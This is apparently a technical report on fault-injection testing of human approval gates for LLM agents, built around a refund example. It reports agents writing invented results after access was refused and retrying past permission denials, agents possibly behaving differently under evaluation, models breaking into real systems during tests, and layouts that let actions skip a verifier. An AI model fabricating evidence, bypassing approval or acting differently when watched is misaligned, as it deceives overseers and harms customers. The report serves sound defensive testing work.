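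Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. Much of the drop was unavoidable, because 91% of the fault mix was permanent faults, which affect every later call. If a tool is broken for the whole run, the agent can't get the information it needs, so a low score doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong. The experiment shows very little about temporary faults, since only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were temporary or intermittent.

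A language model assigned the scores, and it sometimes rated the wrong behaviour higher. In a map task, the agent reported that its search tool was unavailable and offered to try another approach, but it scored zero on every measure. In a unit-conversion task, the agent calculated the answers from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but only 1.2 for its use of tools. No fault affected that run, because the agent never called the tool.

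Iannillo and colleagues addressed this problem by adding a score that gives credit for a result only if the agent's use of tools was at least minimally appropriate. Faults caused a loss of 63% on that score, compared with 58% on the original. Skipping a calculator does little harm if the arithmetic is right, but a refund needs approval even when the amount is right. A similar score for refunds would therefore have to give no credit for a payment made without approval.

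The runs also show that agents often treat permanent errors as temporary. In one run, all three tools denied access. The agent wrote "Might be permission issue" and "Could stop", but kept trying until it ran out of turns. The study excluded workflows that involve people, so it doesn't show how agents respond to a manager's refusal.

Wrong data can be harder for agents to handle than a tool failure. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations by changing the responses from their tools. The configurations passed an average of 9.2 tests out of 10 for faults in running a tool, but only 4.8 for faults in the quality of its data. With no error message to show that something went wrong, a plausible but wrong order total could go straight into the request that the manager sees.

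### Faults in messages

AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that changes the model's replies before they reach the scaffold. It can replace a reply with an error, cut it short, empty it or garble it, and has 65 such configurations. The project tested five agent systems with four models, mostly on programming, mathematics and general knowledge. MapCoder, in which several agents work in a fixed order, was the worst affected. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt fell by about 49 percentage points on one programming test. A single agent with tools lost less than one point, but on a different test, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

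Truncated replies did more damage than errors or timeouts. The scaffold could recognize an error and try again, but a truncated reply could look complete. Diagnosing truncation afterwards was only 4.3% accurate. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested diagnosis separately, using records of 275 runs with the fault labels removed. Language models again had low accuracy in identifying the fault and its location.

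In AgentChaos, MapCoder did worst with all four models, but the order of the other three systems in the comparison depended on the model. EvoMAC, for instance, lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with GPT-5.2. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the systems rank the same with every model and that their design therefore determines how robust they are.

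At the retailer, a damaged tool call would reach the scaffold before the approval check. Injecting this kind of fault can test whether the manager sees a wrong amount and notices it, but not what happens when the check itself breaks.

Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the messages that agents send each other. They ran 100 tasks with three models and three layouts, and about 15,900 of the planned faults took effect. In the sequential layout, a worker agent sends its evidence to a verifier, which checks it and passes it to the agent that makes the final decision. In the flat layout, the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor checks the evidence and makes the final decision.

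| Layout | Tasks completed despite a fault |
|---|---|
| Sequential | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | 3.2% |
| Flat | 53.0% |

In a matched comparison, switching to the flat layout made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5%. Almost all of the benefit came from runs with faults on the way to the verifier, because the direct route still delivered the evidence to it.

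That direct route goes around the verifier. A second route helps deliver information, but in an approval gate it would let an action bypass approval. If the manager took the verifier's place in the flat layout, the coverage search described earlier would find a path from the proposed refund to the payment that skips the manager. A team that chose a layout by these success rates alone would choose the flat one, which would let a refund go out without approval.

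Final success can also hide earlier errors. In a smaller test of the flat layout, every run with a fault completed its task, but 97.2% had accepted incorrect evidence at some point. When Zhou and colleagues added a check on the evidence, all the runs still succeeded and none were recorded as accepting incorrect evidence.

Some tasks had a stricter definition of success that required the right evidence as well as the right answer. In one run, a fault removed three required fields from a message, and the verifier accepted the message anyway. The run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. A refund test could apply the same rule by requiring a matching approval record for every payment.

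Failures caused by messages with missing content were also the hardest to notice, and 76% of them produced no immediate warning. When the message to the verifier never arrived, every failure was immediately visible. An approval that reaches the scaffold without its amount or order number may therefore be harder to notice than one that never arrives.

### How an error reaches the model

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and varied how the software presented the same error to the model. The tests used three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the value when the error names one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent error, such as a denied permission. The tests had no human approver, but the permanent errors are closer to a manager's refusal than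 anything in the benchmarks above.

The presentation had a large effect on some models. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B after permanent errors:

| How the software presented the error | Share of cases in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| It left the error in the tool's result | 95% |
| It removed the failed call and added a note to an earlier message | 2% |
| It kept the failed call and added the same note in a new message | 100% |

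The note described the failure, said that retrying wouldn't help and included an instruction to inform the user. With the version that removed the failed call, a smaller Llama model stopped in none of 60 cases, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again." Most models from other families behaved about the same with either kind of note.

Some scaffolds clear old tool results to save space, which could remove a manager's refusal from the conversation. Keeping the refusal and repeating it in a new message is probably safer. A binding gate would stop the refund either way, but the manager would get fewer repeated requests if the refusal stayed in the conversation.

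Woo and colleagues also tested a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With the failed call kept and the note in a new message, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, it did so in seven runs and wrote a file of invented results in the other five. The test covered only two models and six tasks, but the risk for an approval gate is serious. If the retailer's agent can't open the customer's photos, it might invent a description of the damage, and the manager would approve the refund on false evidence.

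Advice that helps an agent recover from an error can be dangerous if the software giving it misclassifies the error. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, the advice raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. The software gave the right advice for 30% of those errors, the wrong advice for 4% and none for the rest. If it misclassified a manager's refusal as a temporary fault, it would advise the agent that a retry should work. Woo and colleagues say the retry advice should apply only to calls that are safe to repeat.

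### Task success without approval

The main studies inject faults in different places, but none of them breaks the connection between the scaffold and an approval service:

| Study | Where the fault or change occurs | Models | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Tool calls | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | The correct final state |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Tool calls | Two gpt-oss models | A high rating from a language model |
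| AgentChaos | The model's replies | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8 | A correct answer at the first attempt |
| Zhou and colleagues | Messages between agents | DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models | A completed task, in some cases with the right evidence |
| Woo and colleagues | The way a tool error reaches the model | 13 open models | The right next step, or a completed task |

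The percentages can't be ranked against each other. A 60% drop in a language model's ratings when tools mostly stay broken isn't comparable with a 7.5% drop in correct final states when most calls still work. Several studies suggest that the software around the model matters more than the choice of model, but the evidence varies in strength. Iannillo and colleagues call their result on scaffolds suggestive, and the Llama results show that the choice of model can matter a great deal.

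None of the five scores whether an action had a valid approval. A simple example shows why that matters. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 refund requests, of which a manager would approve 90 and refuse 10. The approval service is down for 20 of them, including two that the manager would refuse. The benchmark counts a request as correct if the customer ends up with the money exactly when the manager would have agreed. Using the earlier costs of $4,000 for a wrong refund and $20 for a delayed one, the results are:

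| | Gate fails open | Gate fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests scored as correct | 98 | 82 |
| Refunds paid without approval | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 2 | 0 |
| Good refunds delayed | 0 | 18 |
| Cost to the retailer | $8,000 | $360 |

The gate that fails open scores 16 points higher and costs the retailer about 22 times as much. If the benchmark contained only refunds that the manager would approve, that gate would score 100%. A developer who used the score to choose or improve a scaffold would end up weakening the approval gate.

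ToolMaze avoids part of this problem by counting a run as passed if the agent stops after a permanent fault. In the refund case, a test would have to count stopping as correct whenever the approval service is down, even if the customer deserves the money.

A benchmark also has to confirm that the fault occurred. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, 55 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on received no fault, usually because the agent called no tool or the program had selected an intermittent fault that never occurred. Those runs averaged 6.93 for task completion, compared with 2.72 for runs that received a fault. Zhou and colleagues excluded 318 runs because no fault had occurred in them. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the injected fault on the record of the step it affected, which makes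 it easier to check that the fault occurred.

The experiments by Xu and by Deng and colleagues come closer to testing a gate because both counted unauthorized actions separately from other failures. Counted that way, the example's fail-open gate has 20 unapproved payments, and its fail-closed gate has 18 unfinished refunds. But Xu's ten fault classes don't include an approval service that stops responding, and the main comparison by Deng and colleagues used pauses and human decisions with a working approval step.

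## Testing an approval gate under faults

The retailer has to write its own tests to find out whether its refund gate still works when something breaks. The tests need the gate itself, a stand-in for the payment service, a scripted manager that answers each request as the tester chooses, and an injector that causes a chosen fault at a chosen moment. No real money moves, and most of the tests can run without a language model.

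### Five properties to check

| Property | A result that would break it |
|---|---|
| No payment without a valid, matching approval | The scaffold pays $1,100 on an approval for $1,000 |
| At most one payment per approval | A restarted run pays the $1,000 again |
| A refusal stays a refusal | The scaffold loses the manager's "no" and pays $4,000 |
| A broken check blocks the refund | The approval service is down and the refund goes out |
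| Approved work finishes, or staff learn that it hasn't | The manager approves $1,000, no payment follows, and nobody notices |

The properties overlap, but testing each one catches faults that a careless test of the others could miss. For example, some gates might write an approval record themselves when the approval service is down. A test that only looked for a record would pass such a gate, so the tester should also keep a list of what the scripted manager clicked.

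A gate that never issues a refund could satisfy the first four properties, and one that also reports every refund as unfinished could satisfy all five. The tests therefore need control runs without a fault, in which each approved refund must go out exactly once. The team should also count how many approved refunds still go out after a brief fault, to check whether the gate abandons refunds it could have completed.

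The team can also test invalid approvals without causing a fault. It gives the payment code an approval that has expired, is for another order, comes from somebody without authority over refunds, or has already been used for a payment, and checks that no money goes out. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran a small test of this kind by assigning invented credentials to their public review records, with about a quarter of the credentials missing, expired or for the wrong role. Their rule for reusing approvals blocked every invalid approval. It blocked between 17% and 30% of attempted reuses, depending on the dataset, but those percentages depend on the mix of credentials the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often real approvals are invalid.

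### Counting payments at the payment service

The scaffold's log is least reliable in the runs that matter most, because the fault can damage the log as well as the refund:

| What happens | The scaffold's log | The payment service |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmation gets lost | One failed attempt | One payment |
| The network delivers the request twice, and the service ignores the key | One successful attempt | Two payments |
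| The scaffold crashes just after the payment | No result | One payment |
| The scaffold logs a success too early, then crashes | One successful attempt | No payment |

Xu counted effects separately at the target, so the test could identify two kinds of discrepancy that the ledger alone would not show. An "orphaned" effect happened at the target but has no final entry in the ledger. A "lost" effect is one that the scaffold reported as complete although nothing had happened.

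The stand-in payment service should run as a separate process, so that a crash in the scaffold doesn't erase the count. It also has to treat idempotency keys exactly as the real service does. If the real service deletes keys after 24 hours and the stand-in keeps them forever, a gate could pass every test and still allow a second payment when a retry comes more than 24 hours later. If the payment provider has a test system, a few runs against it would help catch such differences.

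The test oracle then compares the payments with the approval records, the scripted manager's clicks and what staff see at the end:

```python
def verdict(run):
    paid = set()
    for p in run.payments:                     # from the stand-in payment service
        approval = run.approvals.get(p.request)
        if approval is None or not approval.covers(p):
            return "fail"                      # no valid, matching approval
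        if p.request not in run.approve_clicks:
            return "fail"                      # the manager never clicked "approve"
        if p.request in paid:
            return "fail"                      # second payment on one approval
        paid.add(p.request)
    for request in run.approve_clicks:
        report = run.reports.get(request)      # what staff see at the end
        if report not in ("paid", "needs attention"):
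            return "fail"                      # approved work disappeared
        if report == "paid" and request not in paid:
            return "fail"                      # reported as paid, but no money moved
    return "pass" if run.fault_happened else "unknown"
```

If the fault never occurred, the function returns "unknown", unless there was a payment without approval, which still counts as a failure. The fault may never have occurred in 500 of Xu's original trials on each platform. The retailer should repeat an unknown run until it gets a pass or a failure.

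### The fault matrix

A fault can interrupt the refund at six points. Five kinds of fault can occur at each one, and each can be brief or persistent, which makes ten cases per point:

| Point | What should happen there | Approved | Refused | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | The scaffold asks the approval service, which stores the request | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Notify | The service shows the request to the manager | 10 | 10 | 10 |
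| Decide | The service stores the manager's answer | 10 | 10 | – |
| Return | The scaffold reads the answer | 10 | 10 | – |
| Pay | The scaffold sends the refund to the payment service | 10 | – | – |
| Record | The scaffold stores the result | 10 | – | – |
| **Total** | **120 cases** | **60** | **40** | **20** |

"Approved" here means the scripted manager would approve the request if asked. If the check is down for the whole run, nobody asks the manager, and the right result is no payment. If the gate works, a refused request can reach only the first four points and an unanswered one only the first two, so the gate has already failed if either reaches "pay".

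The five faults differ mainly in what the other side has done by the time the scaffold notices a problem. At the "pay" point they look like this:

| Fault | What happens to the refund |
|---|---|
| Exception | The call fails at once and the service pays nothing |
| Timeout | The service pays after the scaffold has stopped waiting |
| Lost reply | The service pays at once, but the confirmation never arrives |
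| Duplicate delivery | The service receives the same request twice |
| Crash and restart | The scaffold stops just after sending the request and resumes from its saved state |

At first, the scaffold can't distinguish the timeout from the lost reply. The test needs both because a check made immediately afterwards finds the payment in only one of the two cases.

A brief fault happens once and the next attempt works, so it tests whether the gate recovers correctly. A persistent fault continues until the scaffold stops retrying, and tests what the scaffold does then. If the scaffold crashes at every restart, it can't report the unfinished refund, so a separate program, such as the one that compares approvals with payments, has to send the warning.

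The same fault has a different effect at each point. A duplicate at "notify" gives the manager two notices and may lead to two clicks. A duplicate at "return" delivers one approval twice, and the scaffold must not treat it as permission for two refunds. The team should write down the expected result for each of the 120 cases before running any of them. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the gate does.

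Most of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied needed two or three events in a particular order. Each case in the matrix already combines a decision with a fault, and some add a restart, but none combines two faults. For approved refunds, the six points form 15 pairs, each with 100 possible combinations of faults, so testing them all would take another 1,500 runs, or 25 minutes at one second each. The team should also add the missing cases for late clicks and withdrawn approvals, and keep a second, smaller refund waiting during every run to check whether the gate mixes up the two answers.

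A final check on the matrix is to see which exception handlers in the gate's code ran during the tests. Any handler that never ran needs its own test case.

### A refusal that never arrives

In this case the manager refuses the $4,000 refund, and a persistent fault at "return" loses the reply:

1. The test supplies a tool call that proposes the refund, and the scaffold sends it to the approval service.
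2. The scripted manager refuses, and the service stores the refusal.
3. The injector cuts the connection before the answer reaches the scaffold, and does the same on every later attempt.
4. The scaffold gives up and decides what to do.
5. The oracle compares the records.

A correct gate leaves the refund unpaid and flags it for staff to review. The `ask_manager` function shown earlier instead gives up after 31 seconds and returns "approved".

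| Record | Correct gate | Gate with `ask_manager` |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's click | Refuse | Refuse |
| Approval service | Refused | Refused |
| Payment service | No payment | $4,000 |
| Scaffold's log | No answer, needs attention | Approved and paid |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The scaffold's log for the faulty gate describes a perfectly normal refund. Only the other three records show that anything went wrong.

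The test could miss this bug in two ways. If the injector lost only one reply, the second attempt would return the refusal and both gates would pass. If the test ended after ten seconds, it would stop before the payment and pass the faulty gate. The test should run until the scaffold has no more work scheduled. This is quick with a simulated clock that the test can move forward.

### A crash just after the payment

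Here the manager approves the $1,000 refund, and the scaffold crashes once at "record":

1. The scaffold saves an idempotency key and sends the refund.
2. The stand-in service pays $1,000 and notes the payment.
3. The injector stops the scaffold before it can store the confirmation, then restarts it.
4. The scaffold finds a refund with a key but no result, and sends it again with the same key.
5. The service recognizes the key and returns the original confirmation.

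The run passes, with one approval, one payment and a report marked "paid". A gate that created a new key after the restart would fail because it would pay $2,000. A gate that treated the missing result as a failed payment and closed the case would also fail. The customer would have received the right amount, but the gate's incorrect records could lead somebody to pay again.

Bindschaedler and colleagues make it harder to create a new key by mistake. They compute the key from a hash of the approval record, so a restarted program that still has the record always gets the same key.

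The injector has to trigger the crash on an event, in this case the payment. If the gap between the payment and the stored confirmation lasts five milliseconds in a ten-second run, a randomly timed crash would hit it about once in 2,000 tries. Before accepting the verdict, the tester should check that the payment came before the crash and that the scaffold restarted.

### What a clean result proves

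Suppose the team runs each of the 120 cases 25 times with a live model, 3,000 runs in all, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of missing a bug that appears in 5% of runs |
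|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost none |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none |

The 3,000 clean runs put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, but only for a mixture in which each of the 120 cases is equally common. Each case had just 25 runs, so its own upper bound is about 11%. One case could fail in one run out of nine while the mixture failed less than 0.1% of the time, and during an outage at the retailer, that case might keep occurring. Lowering the bound to 0.1% for each case would take about 3,000 clean runs per case, or 360,000 in total.

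The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which can matter a great deal. In Xu's example, if the trials with lost or delayed responses were independent, the gap in repeated effects between the fail-open and full versions would have a probability below 10⁻¹⁹ of arising by chance. But the trials reused 12 cases. Counted by case, the full version did better in eight and equally well in four, which raises the probability to 0.8%, or about 10% after correcting for the 13 comparisons in that part of the study. Xu presents this only as an illustration, but it shows why repeating a few cases is no substitute for testing more cases.

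### Recorded outputs and live models

For most of the matrix, the team can avoid these statistics by removing chance from the test. It records the model's tool calls once and replays them to the gate in every run, as Xu did. If the test also controls the clock, the message order and the moment of the fault, the gate will do the same thing every time, and one run per case is enough. The team can check this by running each case a few times at the start. If the results differ, something that affects timing is still uncontrolled, and the team must either control it or go back to counting repeated runs.

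A gate test needs fixed model outputs, the real gate, and a stand-in payment service that responds to whatever it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe four kinds of replay, from displaying a stored run without executing anything to repeating every step against live services. They tested only the display, which would be useless here because the gate's code wouldn't run. The payment service's replies can't come from a recording either, because a recording can't show a second payment that didn't happen in the original run.

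The recordings also have to cover what the model does after the fault, because a single recorded tool call tests only the scaffold's own retries. The team can add continuations in which the model proposes the same refund again, changes the amount slightly, or gives up.

A live model is necessary when the question is about the model itself:

| Question | Recorded outputs | Live model |
|---|---|---|
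| Does a broken check block the refund? | One run per case | Not needed |
| Does a restart pay the customer twice? | One run per case | Not needed |
| How often does the agent propose a refused refund again? | Can't answer | Many runs |
| Does the agent tell the customer that a refund is unfinished? | Can't answer | Many runs |

Live runs can also produce tool calls that nobody thought of, and the team should add those to the recordings.

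Individual live runs vary a great deal, so comparing one faulty run with one normal run would reveal little about the fault's effect. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* compared runs with and without faults, using five runs per task in each condition. Delaying one model call by a second lengthened runs of ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together, by 48 seconds on average. The median was only 14 seconds, so a minority of very long runs must have raised the average, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. A short delay early in a run could also grow until an approval expires.

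### Why every case has to pass

An agent's behaviour can affect which errors occur, so testing with random faults is not enough for AI control. The worst case can be worse than the average failure rate suggests. The retailer should therefore require the gate to pass every case, including those it considers unlikely, and shouldn't weight cases by how often each fault has happened in the past. If the gate passes 119 of 120 cases, the team should keep it out of use until they have fixed the remaining failure.

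Testing the gate with a fixed set of recorded tool calls, good and bad, also means that the result doesn't depend on how the agent behaves during the test. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with five partner agencies, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A live agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently in real use.

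A gate that passes every case can still fail under other faults, because the matrix contains only faults that the team thought of and the oracle can be wrong. As a simple safeguard, the team can keep a deliberately defective gate in the test suite, such as one that fails open, and run the same cases on it. If the defective gate passes, the injector or the oracle has stopped working.

### Keeping the tests away from real systems

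In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The instructions said the tests were offline, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins.

The retailer should therefore test the isolation instead of relying on a setting or an instruction. Before each session, a small program inside the test environment can try to reach the real payment service and a public website, and cancel the session if either responds. The test environment should hold only dummy credentials, so that the real service would reject a refund even if the network block failed. Outgoing e-mail also needs a stand-in, or customers may receive messages about refunds that don't exist. After the session, somebody should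 confirm that the real payment account shows no refunds from the test.

Stand-ins make the test safer but less realistic. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends a test environment that resembles the real one as closely as possible, but also recommends weighing this against the risk of giving agents access to real tools too early. A test of a refund gate can use the real approval service and scaffold, with their real settings, because only the parts that move money or contact people need stand-ins.

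Some problems appear only in the live system, such as an alert that goes to somebody who has left the company. The retailer can look for these with a drill in production, but only with an action it can easily undo. It could put a temporary hold on a test customer's order, if the hold has to pass through the same gate. It should not use a refund, because it may be unable to get the money back. The drill should cut off only the test customer's requests, end automatically after a few minutes, and have a named person who can stop it sooner.

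The team should rerun the whole matrix after every update to the agent framework because, as Cursor's `null` bug showed, an update can break a gate without any change to the retailer's own code. IMDA advises organizations to decide in advance which changes trigger a review. For this gate, the list should include new versions of the scaffold, the operating system and the payment interface, as well as changes to hooks and approval rules. With recorded outputs and a simulated clock, the 120 cases should take minutes, so the tests can run automatically before each release. When the model changes, the team should also do new live runs and record the outputs.

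### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to recommend parts of such a test. ASD's ACSC and its partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organizations to try agents in a sandbox before real use and to consider chaos testing. They recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person by default. They also recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval. The American agency CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May.

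The recommendations are brief, however. The agencies mention chaos testing in one line, as an example, without listing faults or defining a pass. The assessments of human approval cover whether an agent can bypass it, not whether the approval step survives a crash. The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and a retailer that followed this advice strictly might not let an agent handle $4,000 refunds at all.

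The agencies suggest System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards that arise from interactions between parts, even when no single part is broken. It could help find cases that the matrix of broken steps misses. For each control action, such as the manager's approval, an analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or too late. Asking about a late approval leads the analyst to the expired approval and the late click, neither of which is in the matrix.

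Singapore's framework states the fail-closed rule more directly. Version 1.5, from May 2026, recommends "denying action by default when approval infrastructures fail", and gives unreachable supervisors as an example. IMDA's original version, from January, had no such line in its advice on human oversight. The framework also tells organizations to test whether an agent asks for human approval when it should and, as a separate test, how it responds to errors. A gate could pass both and still fail open if the approval test used a working approval service and the error test broke some other tool. A retailer following the framework should combine the two by testing the request for approval while the approval service is down.

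IMDA also recommends auditing the people who approve actions by tracking how often they reject or change requests and how quickly they respond. These figures would be most useful after a drill or a real outage, when approvers receive a backlog of requests all at once and software tests can't show whether they are rushing.
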